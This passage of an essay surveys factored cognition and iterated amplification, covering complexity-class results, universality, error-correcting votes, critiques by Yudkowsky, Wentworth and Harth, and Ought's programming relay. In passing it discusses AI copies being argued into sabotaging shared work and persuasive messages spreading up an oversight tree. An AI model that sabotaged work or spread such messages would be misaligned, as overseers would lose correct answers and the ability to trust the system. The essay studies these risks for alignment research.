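Suppose the overseer wants the proof in a formal language, where checking a line only requires following rules. The language has 64 symbols, including a blank, and some proof of the exercise fits into 1,000 characters. She asks 64 assistants, "Does any proof begin like this?", and gives each a different first symbol. Each assistant adds every possible second symbol and puts the question to 64 assistants of her own, and so on down the tree. The workers on the thousandth level receive complete texts. They check these texts, delegating single lines if they run short of time, and send up either a proof or "no". Everyone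 above passes on the first proof she receives.

None of the workers needs to know what a group is, or to think of counting the elements that commute with *a*. But the thousandth level has 64<sup>1000</sup> workers, or about 10<sup>1806</sup>, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

The workers could carry out any other algorithm in the same mechanical way. Ought points out that they could act as the interpreter of a programming language, each performing one small step. So the tree could run any program that solves a given task, but the workers may be unable to come up with that program in short sessions.

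Nobody would run the proof search in full, because a model would learn to imitate its results. In the first round of training, the model would learn to complete proofs that lack only their last symbol, which takes at most 64 checks per proof. In the next round it would learn to complete proofs that lack two symbols, and so on. After 500 rounds, it would have to judge whether a half-written proof can be finished, which is hard even for an experienced mathematician. The tree defines the right answer, but it doesn't give the model any clever way to find it.

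Automating most of the work wouldn't be enough either. If a model took over 90% of the workers' actions, people would still have to perform 10<sup>1805</sup> of them. Ought concludes that the model has to replace entire subtrees and learn to do so from a non-exponential amount of data.

Brute force also removes the main reason for using people. Workers who can run any program can run a harmful one, such as an AI system that none of them understands. Each worker would apply a rule to a few symbols, so her good intentions would not affect the result. The overseer could forbid them to run programs they don't understand, but then the argument that they can run any program would no longer apply.

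The existence of such a tree shows that a fifteen-minute limit alone doesn't make a proof impossible to find. But it gives us very little evidence about whether people could find subquestions that make the search small, as the 19 people in the imaginary session had to.

### Which problems the tree can reach

Complexity theory makes the claim about reach more exact. It sorts problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the length *n* of the input:

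- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³.
- PSPACE contains those that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains those that a program can solve in exponential time, where the number of steps is at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in *n*.

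For an input of length 100, *n*³ is a million and 2<sup>*n*</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>. PSPACE contains P, and EXP contains PSPACE. Some problems in EXP provably lie outside P, and most computer scientists believe that some in PSPACE do too.

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger applies these classes to proposals for training AI. He treats the human as a polynomial-time algorithm and assumes that training produces a model that is optimal for its training objective. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for each problem in it, the human has some strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly in every case. Imitating a single human accesses only P. Hubinger first proved that weak HCH, in which every question goes to a fresh copy of the human and the copies exchange only text, accesses PSPACE.

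A board game illustrates how a tree can reach PSPACE. Suppose the game has no draws, each player always has ten possible moves, and it ends after 40 moves. A worker receives a position and has to say whether the player to move can force a win. She asks ten assistants the same question about the ten positions that can come next. She answers yes if at least one assistant answers no, because the player can then move to a position from which the opponent can't force a win. The game has 10<sup>40</sup> possible endings, but the tree has only 40 levels and each worker compares ten replies. Debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, also reaches PSPACE, but if the number of rounds is fixed in advance, the known result covers only a smaller class.

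In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger strengthens his result for the tree by having the workers simulate a Turing machine. This is a simple model of a computer, with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, a current state and a fixed table of rules. At each step, the rules determine which symbol the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The workers pass down two kinds of question:

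- What state is the machine in after step *i*, and what symbol is under its head?
- What symbol is *j* cells away from the head after step *i*?

A worker with the first kind of question asks for the state and the symbol one step earlier, and the symbols in the two neighbouring cells, then applies the rule. A worker with the second kind works out how the head has just moved and asks what symbol the cell contained before, unless the head has just overwritten it. The overseer at the top asks only about the final step, when the machine has produced its yes-or-no answer.

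These questions stay short even when the computation is enormous, because a step number as large as 2<sup>1000</sup> has only 302 digits. But each answer depends on answers about the step before, so a computation of 2<sup>1000</sup> steps requires a tree with 2<sup>1000</sup> levels.

If the workers answer every question afresh, simulating 100 steps would take more than 10<sup>30</sup> questions, although at most 10,201 of them are different. Storing the answers would therefore make the job feasible, though still tedious.

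In the strong form of HCH, workers remain available for later questions and messages can contain pointers to other workers, so a short message can refer to a number or a tape too long to write out. In principle, this form can solve any problem in R, the class of all yes-or-no problems that a computer can settle in finite time.

| What the workers have | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| No assistants | P |
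| A tree with a polynomial number of levels | PSPACE |
| A tree with no limit on levels | EXP |
| The same, with pointers to workers who remain available | R |

Hubinger's results are lower bounds, so a proposal may access a larger complexity class than his proofs show. He proves that approval-based amplification, in which the overseer scores answers, also accesses EXP.

Textbook exercises are well within this range, since searching for a proof of polynomial length is a problem in PSPACE. But Hubinger lets the human's strategy depend on the problem. The proof for EXP assumes that every worker already has the rules of a machine that solves the problem, but the overseer of a textbook exercise doesn't have such rules.

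The assumption of an optimal model is just as generous. If PSPACE contains problems outside P, no computationally feasible model can answer all the questions that an optimal one would, so an argument that the ideal tree is safe doesn't automatically apply to the model people actually train. Hubinger has described his proofs as something like analogies that help compare how powerful the proposals are in theory, which seems about right.

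### Universality and its threshold

Christiano's case for optimism is based on how people reason, and doesn't require anyone to supply the right program. He asks whether a group of limited workers can become arbitrarily capable through repeated delegation or gets stuck at some level. He calls workers universal if their groups don't get stuck.

*Capability amplification* defines one level of ability as reachable from another if a chain of steps connects them and no step requires more than the team from the previous step can deliver. It defines an obstruction as a threshold that no team of workers from below it can cross.

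A system can improve in every round and still have a ceiling. Suppose the first round makes it 10% better, the second 5%, the third 2.5%, and each later round half as much as the one before. It will never become more than about 21% better than it was at the start. The weak version of factored cognition, that a team beats a single copy, is compatible with such a ceiling.

One of Christiano's examples of an obstruction is a function stored in somebody's brain. That person can hear a sequence of bits, one per second, and then say whether the function gives 0 or 1, but she can't explain how she does it. Listening to a sequence of 100,000 bits takes almost 28 hours. One person could do it, but no tree could if everybody in it has to finish within 24 hours, because the listening can't be split up.

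Christiano's harder example is a very good textbook on general relativity, written by people who each work for one day and have never encountered calculus. It may be impossible to teach any of them the theory in a day. If so, the understanding would have to be spread over many people, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano says only that this "sounds like a hard problem".

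Christiano doesn't require the tree to keep every human ability. In *Universality and security amplification*, he accepts that workers who never see a whole sentence will translate French worse than one translator would, and that the system may end up knowing no French at all. He hopes it could still learn to use dictionaries and French speakers well. He cares whether the workers retain a "core" for reasoning, a set of simple questions that they can answer and could use to build up everything else. If they do, looking up stored human answers to those questions enough times would produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour.

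Christiano argues that if humans are universal, some core must exist, because the set of all questions a human can articulate in a lifetime would be one. He has no comparable argument that humans are universal or that a small core would be enough, and he thinks finding one would require a better understanding of intelligence. The threshold for universality might even fall between two people, so that a tree of one person's copies keeps improving while a tree of the other's gets stuck.

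A high-bandwidth overseer is more likely to reach the threshold for universality than a low-bandwidth one, because she can answer any question the other can and many more. That makes her a good candidate, but it isn't evidence that she has enough time.

*Towards formalizing universality* is Christiano's attempt at an exact definition. The tree has to be better informed than any computation *C* that is simple enough compared with the tree. "Better informed" means that somebody who knew what both of them believed would go by the tree. If the tree put the chance of rain at 30% and *C* put it at 80%, she would expect rain with a probability of 30%. In symbols, this requires

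*E*[*X* | Φ] = *E*[*E*<sub>tree</sub>[*X*] | Φ]

for every bounded quantity *X*. Here *E* is what she expects, *E*<sub>tree</sub> is what the tree expects, and Φ is any suitably simple fact about the beliefs of the tree and of *C*.

No fixed tree can be better informed than every computation, so the definition lets the tree grow with *C*. Christiano hopes that the tree would need only a fixed multiple of *C*'s budget. The definition matters for IDA because *C* could be an AI system trained in the ordinary way. If *C* proposed a computer design with a hidden weakness that an attacker could exploit, a universal tree would know about the weakness.

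Christiano gives informal reasons to think a tree could keep up with some kinds of computation. Suppose ordinary training finds a program that predicts poker games from the rules and the axiom that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he lies. A tree with access to the same past games can check how well the axiom fits them, come to trust it, and then follow the program's deductions. A program that simulates every atom in a room is harder to follow, because the tree also has to discover which atoms make up Bob.

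The hardest programs for a tree to handle are those that predict well for no reason anyone can state. The tree can learn from their record that they are usually right, but it must also work out what their predictions imply about everything else. Christiano suggests how a careful reasoner might do this, but calls the discussion speculative. He remains much more worried about such programs than about AI systems that design other systems by reasoning.

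He doesn't expect that any of the trees he considers would be universal if the people in them were allowed to read anything, because some inputs could make those people behave badly. He imagines workers who read only from a small, safe range of inputs that is still rich enough for universality. He hasn't shown that such a range exists.

### How errors accumulate

The complexity results assume that every reply is correct. Real workers make mistakes, and a long chain of reasoning gives them many opportunities to do so. If an answer depends on 100 pieces, each with a 99% chance of being right, it will be right about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>). With 1,000 pieces, the chance is about one in 23,000. The short 19-person session on groups would succeed 83% of the time if everyone were 99% reliable, and 38% of the time if everyone were 95% reliable.

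The calculation is too pessimistic for some parts of a task. If 20 people each have a 5% chance of thinking of the key idea, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Extra people help here, provided somebody recognises the good idea.

For pieces that do have to be right, several workers can answer the same question and go with the majority. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two workers are wrong. If each is wrong with probability ε, and if they err independently, the majority is wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. When ε is 1%, that comes to 0.03%. The table shows how often the whole answer is right when every piece needs to be:

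| Workers voting on each piece | 100 pieces | 1,000 pieces | 1,000,000 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 97% | 74% | practically 0% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 71% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

A few extra votes therefore make answers much more reliable, and researchers have since used voting to complete a task of a million steps with language models. In a tree of people, asking every question three times at every level multiplies the work by three per level, or by 729 over six levels. IDA avoids most of this extra work by training a new model in each round.

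A simple majority vote among three workers requires two good workers to give the same answer. They will probably agree on 351 × 5,019, but they may propose different transit systems. Christiano suggests that the three workers discuss the question, each propose an answer, and then vote for all the answers they approve of. The group picks at random among the answers with the most votes. He is mainly concerned with workers who occasionally stop trying to help, but ordinary mistakes create the same problem.

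If each worker fails 1% of the time, exactly one of the three fails in about 3% of cases. If the group then picked one of the three proposals at random, the overall failure rate would still be 1%. The vote reduces it only if the two good workers can recognise a good answer better than chance. The workers also lose time to arguing, which matters because they have only fifteen minutes.

In IDA, voting has to reduce errors faster than delegation adds them. Suppose that in each round an answer depends on ten pieces, and the system produces each answer three times and takes the majority. An error rate of 0.1% then falls to 0.03% after one round and 0.003% after two, but a rate of 1% rises to 2.6% and then 13%. Reliability therefore has its own threshold, which in this example is an initial error rate of about 0.35%, above which errors grow with each round.

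All these figures assume independent errors. Suppose workers are still wrong 1% of the time, but a tenth of those errors come from a fault in the question that misleads everyone who reads it. No number of votes can then bring the error rate for a piece below 0.1%, and an answer that needs 1,000 correct pieces is right at most 37% of the time.

Such shared errors are likely when the voters are copies of one model. Christiano notes that a large group of copies of himself can outvote one that misbehaves by chance, but a clever argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will persuade ten. The argument doesn't have to be malicious. In the session on groups, three checkers who saw only a faulty restatement of a theorem would probably all make the same mistake, and their vote wouldn't reveal it.

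## What is lost when nobody in the tree understands the whole task?

Three checkers who see only a faulty restatement of a theorem can all approve a bad proof. Someone who had worked through the whole exercise might have wondered why the proof was suddenly so short and caught the mistake. Nobody in the tree sees the whole task, and the main objections to factored cognition concern what is lost as a result.

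### Notes in place of experience

An expert's understanding takes years to form, but no worker in the tree lasts longer than a day. The usual reply is that workers can leave notes on the facts they found, the methods that failed and what to try next.

This works for a lot of what experts know. The helpers with the group exercise would have benefited from a note saying that a group of order *p*² need not consist of repetitions of a single element, with the two light switches as the example. Such a note takes ten seconds to read and might save a helper a whole shift.

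It works less well for skills. Harth uses the term "cognitive primitive" for anything a person can do in a single mental step without being able to inspect how she does it. Most adults can answer 2 × 17 this way. A chess player who sees at a glance that her opponent's bishop is the problem is also using a primitive, but one that took thousands of games to acquire. She can write "watch the bishop", which helps in this position but won't help the reader see the danger in the next one.

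Suppose learning a skill takes 300 practice problems at one minute each, or five hours in total. Twenty workers with fifteen minutes each can solve all 300, but each solves only fifteen, and the twenty-first starts with advice from the others but no practice. Harth concludes that workers can't acquire any primitive that needs more examples than they have time for, which excludes much of what people call intuition.

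A defender of IDA can answer that the trained model does last. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to approximate what a slow search would have found without running the search, and a model trained on millions of sessions might develop similar intuitions that no worker has. But training rewards the model only for matching the team's answers. It can learn to reach those answers faster, but it isn't rewarded for learning things the team would never have found. So the notes cover knowledge that people can state. For everything else, the tree has to reach the expert's answer by slow, explicit reasoning, and the main disagreement is over whether it can.

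### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, doubts that it can. Christiano had asked him to name a task that such a system could never complete, and in 2018 Yudkowsky proposed inventing Hessian-free optimisation. He imagined copies of an agent that each run for at most one day. The agent starts out knowing only arithmetic but is smart enough to understand algebra by the evening. Yudkowsky asked how any number of these copies would invent the method.

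Hessian-free optimisation is a method of training neural networks. Ordinary training uses how steeply the error falls as each parameter changes. This method also uses how the slope itself changes, but avoids writing out the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that contains this information. For a network with a million parameters, the table would have a trillion entries.

Yudkowsky chose the example because he knows of no everyday comparison that would let someone who doesn't know calculus use it to design anything. Explaining a second derivative as acceleration doesn't get you to the method. Even if a good enough metaphor existed, he thinks people who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it. The copies could mechanically run a program that does the inventing, but he says they would then be like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer.

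Yudkowsky also draws a conclusion about safety from John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules so well that the room's replies are fluent Chinese. This man can't express his own taste in restaurant orders. Similarly, he argues, a kind and honest worker can't stop the tree from using Hessian-free optimisation for something terrible if she understands neither the method nor the thoughts that use it.

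Christiano answers that he never claimed that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. In his view, a system becomes misaligned when something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds capability but not harmful optimisation, and repeat. He expects that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers, and he thinks such a system could do things that seem harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation. He suggests finding and testing simple tasks on which his intuitions and Yudkowsky's differ.

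He concedes that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for as long as she likes. Yudkowsky uses a Go program to show why this matters. Suppose a network's moves improve a little the longer it runs, and you train a second network to immediately produce the moves the first would reach after 100 steps. If the first network stops improving at some point, so does the second, because neither is trained on who won the game. An IDA system likewise depends on where its overseers' own judgement would end up if they kept thinking.

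Christiano's reply on safety corrects a misreading, but it requires somebody to notice harmful optimisation while seeing only a small part of it, which is demanding. On capability, neither gives the other much reason to change his mind. The example of people who know only arithmetic is harsher than it needs to be, because nobody would staff a real tree with them. It is better read as a stand-in for ideas that are as far beyond today's experts as calculus is beyond a child. Yudkowsky says he would worry less about a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, but Christiano can't offer that because training needs many short recorded sessions.

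### Teams in which everyone means well

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, draws on experience of workplaces to describe HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. He called this argument a rant and warned that his considered opinions are usually kinder. HCH's defenders say that everyone in the tree is trying to help, unlike in a real bureaucracy. Wentworth replies that most real bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help, and that bureaucracies are incompetent because good coordination is scarce.

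In one of his examples, a business owner who knows what she wants works with a lawyer who knows the law, and they usually write a worse contract than an owner with legal expertise would write alone. For centuries people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but he sees no good general solution.

In the discussion that followed, a commenter who had worked on many engineering teams said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with heavily overlapping knowledge. The best fix for a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear once somebody discovers what the customers really need. The commenter thinks the project would collapse if you replaced the ten with 100 people who each spent a tenth of the time.

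Wei Dai, another participant, objected that economists attribute most of the inefficiency of firms to people's differing interests, which copies of one person wouldn't have. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about twenty people who all wanted the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems. Somebody else described housemates during the pandemic who trusted each other completely but didn't know how much risk a dinner with friends would pose to the others, and who spent hours every week negotiating rules. Most of the negotiating stopped once they agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid a dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of infection.

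Rohin Shah's reply to Wentworth seems the best one. The same model plays every worker in IDA, so developing a good way of working together takes no more effort when there are more workers. A firm that sends 10,000 employees on a one-week course loses 10,000 weeks of work, whereas the model needs to learn the method only once. Wentworth accepts this, but says that it should then be central to the proposals, and that people should be testing such methods on humans now. He is less impressed by Shah's argument that a tree of 2<sup>100</sup> workers would have strategies that no human organisation has, because in his experience bureaucracies get worse as they grow.

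The size of a very large tree creates another problem. Wentworth imagines a worker far down who ignores her task and sends up a message that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with a catchy argument attached. If one worker in 10,000 does this, a level of a million workers produces 100 such messages. The people above pass on whichever they find most convincing, so the messages that spread best reach the top, whether or not they are true. This can happen even if every worker is sincere.

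Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, objected mainly to the form of the rant. He said it states a one-sided and probably somewhat mistaken position and leaves other people to correct it. Elsewhere he explains why Ought deliberately withholds the larger context from the workers. If each step can use only what somebody has written down for it, the record has to contain all the reasoning that led to the conclusion. He also expects this approach to work for more complex tasks than a single chain of reasoning that keeps getting longer.

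Stuhlmüller considers cause and effect a promising area for task decomposition. To find out how caffeine affects lifespan, one worker could identify a bodily process that links the two, another could estimate how caffeine affects that process, and a third could estimate how the process affects lifespan. He warns that such reasoning goes wrong if it ignores confounders, which are outside factors that influence both caffeine intake and lifespan. If coffee drinkers also smoke more, for example, all three workers may answer their own questions well even though none of them was asked about smoking.

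So the isolation that Wentworth counts as a drawback also makes it possible to check the work, which is a good reason for a safety project to accept some loss of capability, though that loss could still be large. Ought explains in its *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, that when its early experiments with people failed, it was hard to tell whether the method or the choice of task was at fault.

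Wentworth grants that assembly lines and competitive markets split some work very well. He argues that solving alignment by factoring requires splitting every subproblem, so the approach would fail if people couldn't split even one. This objection is too strong against IDA as Saunders describes it, because IDA only has to match an unaligned competitor, not solve everything. But that competitor might be a single network that knows about the laser, the algorithm and the customer all at once.

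### Ramanujan and the house numbers

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan seems an especially hard case for explicit reasoning. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* asks whether a tree could keep up with an AI theorem-prover that reasoned as he did. The tree would "epistemically dominate" the prover if it were better informed, in Christiano's sense, than the prover.

A friend once gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with from 50 to 500 houses, numbered from 1 upwards. The house numbers below house *x* add up to the same total as those above it. The task is to find *x* and the number of houses, *n*. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he had known the answer was a continued fraction the minute he heard the problem.

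The algebra behind it is short. The two totals are equal when *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2. If we write *m* for 2*n* + 1 and *y* for 2*x*, this becomes

*m*² − 2*y*² = 1,

which is a case of Pell's equation. Its solutions give fractions *m*/*y* that get closer and closer to the square root of 2, namely 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on. Every one of them appears when you cut off the continued fraction 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)) at some point. The fraction 577/408 gives *n* = 288 and *x* = 204.

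A tree could easily solve the puzzle as stated. There are 451 possible values of *n*, so 46 workers could each check up to ten of them to see whether *n*(*n* + 1)/2 is a square number. They would find 288 but learn nothing about longer streets. To get Ramanujan's answer, somebody would have to rewrite the condition as Pell's equation or think to look it up in a book.

According to the essay, people can verify such results through explicit steps, as mathematicians have done for nearly all of Ramanujan's claims, but there is no reason to think that explicit steps could replace the intuition that produced them. Someone replied that the tree could study the theorem-prover, work out why its methods succeed, and then reason in the same way, but doubted that this would be quick. Christiano hopes that the tree would need a fixed multiple of the prover's steps, which might mean ten million steps for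 a prover that takes a million. If the number of steps needed to understand the prover grew with the square of its running time, the tree would need a trillion.

Another commenter under *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* thinks the stories exaggerate the mystery. An experienced mathematician could plausibly see the connection to Pell's equation within a minute, and the step from there to continued fractions is standard. Ramanujan is also famous for remarking that 1729, a taxi's number, is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. Bruce Berndt, who has proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, says Ramanujan had written this down years before. Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step.

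This correction makes Ramanujan less of a special case, but it doesn't help the tree much. If his flashes of insight came from hundreds or thousands of hours with continued fractions, they were an extreme form of ordinary expertise, and no worker in the tree has the hours to develop that either. A tree that could replace an ordinary mathematician's training could probably replace his too.

### One person thinking for a century

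Long training may matter less than it seems, because experts also solve problems piece by piece. Harth makes this point by asking readers to write down their thoughts while they work out 12 × 17. Most will find that they think of 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, then 170 + 34. Choosing a present for a friend also breaks into smaller questions, such as what her hobbies are and what she has complained about lately.

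Harth then compares a worker at the top of a tree, who has an hour, with one person who thinks for a hundred years. Both split problems into subproblems and can base each new question on the answers so far, so both use factored cognition. If everyone thinks by splitting problems, the objection that hard problems don't split looks much weaker.

But Harth ends up pessimistic about the tree, because the person who thinks for a century can switch between asking and answering millions of times and the worker can't. He considers how much each answer helps. It can't be a fixed share of the problem. If you want to write 1/(*a* + *bi*) as an ordinary complex number, being told how to make the denominator real nearly finishes the job, but no single answer gets you noticeably closer to deciding whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He suggests that an answer instead adds a fixed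 share *c* of what you already understand, because people who understand more ask better questions. After *t* questions, understanding has grown by a factor of

(1 + *c*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

Suppose a fifteen-minute worker asks 20 questions, and each excellent answer increases her understanding by half. Together, the answers multiply her understanding by about 3,300. The lone thinker has to answer her own questions in a few seconds, so suppose each answer helps her only a thousandth as much. She needs about 16,200 questions to catch up, which takes less than 23 hours at five seconds per question and leaves her the rest of the century to keep thinking.

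The numbers are invented, but the model shows where a tree could get stuck. At some level of difficulty, 20 questions aren't enough even if every reply is perfect. A worker who receives such a problem fails, and so does everyone above her who needed the answer. She could ask an assistant which questions to ask, but Harth thinks finding the perfect questions is roughly as hard as solving the problem, because good questions usually depend on the answers to earlier ones.

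Some of this loss can be made up. A thousand workers can start with a thousand different first questions, and the work can continue from whichever got furthest, provided somebody recognises it. It is harder to replace the skills the lone thinker picks up along the way and her memory of things that seemed unimportant when she found them. A worker who answers a subquestion sends back only the answer, although other things they learned may matter more for the overall task. Harth believes that a central concept in his own work on this subject began as a footnote. Pointers to earlier workers would help with missing context, but he doesn't think they would solve the other problems.

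She also knows where she is stuck. Harth says that when he gets stuck, he usually wants another angle on the problem rather than the solution to a subproblem he has already identified. To ask an assistant for another angle, a worker has to explain everything she has tried, which she doesn't have time to do. Harth speculates that finding a way to split the problem may even be most of the work of solving it.

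Harth thought there was an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show that people could solve something like the hardest exercise in an unfamiliar textbook in sessions of at most 30 minutes. Before he worked through the argument, he would have said 50% to 60%. His view is more persuasive than simply denying that thinking can be divided, because it explains why a method that works for one person might fail when spread across many people.

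### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Networks also learn things from data that people have never put into words. A translation model picks up thousands of regularities that no grammar book mentions, and a tree of people with books has no obvious way to access them. If ordinary training uses this knowledge and IDA can't, IDA will produce less capable systems.

Imitative generalisation, also called learning the prior, is a proposal for getting such knowledge into a form that people can use. A computer searches for a set of notes, *z*, that would help people to predict the data. It looks for the notes with the highest score on

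log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *z*).

*P*(*z*) is how plausible a person finds the notes before she sees the data. Each *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is a case, and *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is its correct answer. The second term measures how well she predicts the answers using the notes. People then use the best notes to judge new cases, and a model learns to imitate their judgments.

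Suppose the data are 1,000 photographs of moles, each with a diagnosis of cancerous or harmless. Without notes, a layperson gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 50% each time and scores −693 on the second term (using natural logarithms). One possible note is that cancerous moles have irregular edges. Another is that cancerous moles have a ruler next to them, which fits these photographs because the doctors measured the moles that worried them. If each note raises the probability to 90%, each scores −105, so the choice depends on how plausible the layperson finds them. If she finds the note about edges 1,000 times more plausible as a general rule, its total score is 6.9 points higher.

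A network trained directly on the photographs might have relied on the rulers without anyone noticing, and then failed at a clinic that doesn't use them. With the notes, people can see what the predictions depend on. The method therefore improves safety as well as giving people access to knowledge that nobody had stated before.

For most subjects, however, the notes would be far too long for one person to read. A tree of workers would have to look up the parts relevant to each case, so the method would again depend on splitting tasks well. Some patterns may also be impossible to write down in a way people can understand. Suppose the best predictor of cancer is a weighted average of the brightness of 4,000 pixels. Workers could calculate it from weights listed in the notes, but they would be in the same position as Yudkowsky's dog. Leaving the weights out would make the predictions worse.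 Imitative generalisation may give the tree knowledge that people could understand but hadn't yet worked out, but it seems unlikely to add much that people couldn't understand even in writing. Nobody knows how much of a modern network's ability depends on knowledge that people couldn't understand.

### What a day would change

Giving each worker a day instead of fifteen minutes would do the most to weaken Harth's objection about asking and answering. At the same pace, a worker with eight hours can ask 640 questions instead of 20. In his model, this multiplies her understanding by a 113-digit number. That number isn't credible, but she would understand more.

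Longer sessions also make missing context less serious. A worker who spends a third of her session reading can read about 1,200 words in a fifteen-minute shift and 38,000 in an eight-hour day, so over a full day the notes she reads can include failed attempts and side discoveries. She also has time to check an urgent-sounding message before passing it on, and to learn modest skills. The 300 practice problems take her five hours, which leaves three for the task.

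Otherwise, the objection from expertise is almost unaffected, since ten years of full-time practice is 2,500 such days. The same goes for Ramanujan's long familiarity with continued fractions. Yudkowsky's challenge is no easier to meet, because he already gives each agent a day. Wentworth's colleagues had months together and still struggled to coordinate. A worker who looks at 4,000 pixels for eight hours won't see the pattern any better than one who looks for fifteen minutes.

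## What happened when people tried to solve problems in short shifts?

Harth, Christiano and Yudkowsky mostly argue about hypothetical workers. The most direct test with real people is a programming relay, which Ought lists among its experiments on factored cognition. Ben Goldhaber ran it from September to November 2018, based on an idea from Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the first IDA experiments.

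### Ten minutes each

The players worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. A simple one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The number 5 has six such sums, from 4 + 1 down to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, but 100 has 190,569,291. A good player looks for a rule that gives the count for 100 from the counts for smaller numbers, rather than listing every sum, and then turns the rule into working code.

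The first player received only the problem. She had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player, who had seen none of this work, took over both. The relay continued until somebody had the right answer, which the website could confirm. The organisers thought a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem.

Altogether, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems and worked for 48 hours, the equivalent of 288 full turns, but solved only four:

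| Relay time (minutes) | Ten-minute turns | Estimated time for one person (minutes) | Relay time divided by solo time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 27 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 4 | 24 | 1.7 |
| 70 | 7 | 30 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 60 | 1.7 |

On these four problems, the relay took 70% longer overall than one person would have. IDA could tolerate a much larger slowdown, but the table leaves out the problems the relay failed to solve, which took up about 44 of the 48 hours.

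The low success rate is hard to interpret because 15 of the 40 problems had chains of five people or fewer, so they received at most 50 minutes of work. A lone programmer would have failed at some of them in that time too. The other 25 chains are more informative. Two of the four solved problems took only three and four turns, so it seems just two of these longer chains reached an answer.

Some attempts came close. Thirteen people worked on a problem called A Scoop of Blancmange, and their answer was wrong by 0.00000001. Seven people made good progress on the mathematics of another problem, Empty Chairs, but didn't finish it. Project Euler accepts only the exact answer, so both attempts count as failures.

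### Notes with no next step

One player later recalled that, when they took over from somebody else, they sometimes understood the problem and the partial solution quickly. At other times they opened a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the earlier attempts took the full ten minutes. Ten pages of 400 words each would take sixteen minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a player who read everything could run out of time before contributing.

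The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a specific task to do. One problem about prime numbers needed a fast primality test, which is code that decides whether a number is prime. A programmer can write one in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem, so it makes a good subtask. However, an earlier player had to understand the problem well enough to see that it needed the test.

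Players also found ways to shorten the notes. They crossed out failed ideas and added labels in square brackets so that the next person could see what to skip. On one problem, several players spent their turns tidying the document and writing out the next steps. A reader of the results suggested assigning one player in every few to do only this, because somebody who opens the document expecting to write code will waste time before deciding to reorganise it. A player replied that participants on at least one problem had thought of the same strategy and written it down.

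More explanation doesn't always help the next person. In a separate experiment, people took turns adjusting the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, and could pass on only limited information. The wheels got faster, but people's understanding of them didn't improve. Passing on a theory of why a wheel was fast could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon. But a wheel's speed is easy to measure, while relay players often couldn't tell whether the last change had been an improvement.

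The longest chain had 41 players and worked on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. In a step number, neighbouring digits differ by one, as in 45656. A pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The task was to count the pandigital step numbers of up to 40 digits. The players' program kept a record of the digits used so far in each number, but one line of code wrongly marked the first digit as missing. Nobody found the error in almost seven hours of work, several times as long as the organisers expected one person to need to solve the problem.

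A small test might have exposed the mistake. Only one ten-digit number qualifies, 9876543210, because it has to use every digit once and can't begin with 0. A program that treated the 9 as missing would report none. One person could run this test without reading the code, and another could then check the part that records digits. The chain had plenty of people for both jobs, but each player inherited the whole program and had ten minutes to find out what was wrong with it.

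### How much the relay says about IDA

The organisers drew few conclusions. Their players were new to relays and might have got better with practice, and nobody rigorously compared the relay with people working alone. Goldhaber said afterwards that he couldn't tell whether the trouble came from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

The relay also arranged workers in a chain rather than a tree, as in IDA. A player who needed a primality test had to write it herself or leave a request for the next person, and her turn soon ended either way. An overseer in IDA could ask an assistant for the test and keep working while she still remembered her plan.

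In other ways the players had an easier task than the workers in a tree. They could all read the original problem, they all knew how to program, and they didn't have to solve an exercise in a subject they had never studied. So the relay's failures are weak evidence against IDA, and its four successes are even weaker evidence that newcomers could work through an advanced textbook.

As a result, Goldhaber wanted software that let a player hide everything the next person didn't need, much as Ought's pointers do. He also began to plan each subtask by deciding what it should return to the person who requested it. For example, a request for "a function that takes a whole number and returns yes if it is prime" is easier to hand over than a request to make progress on primes.

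### Strangers paid by the piece

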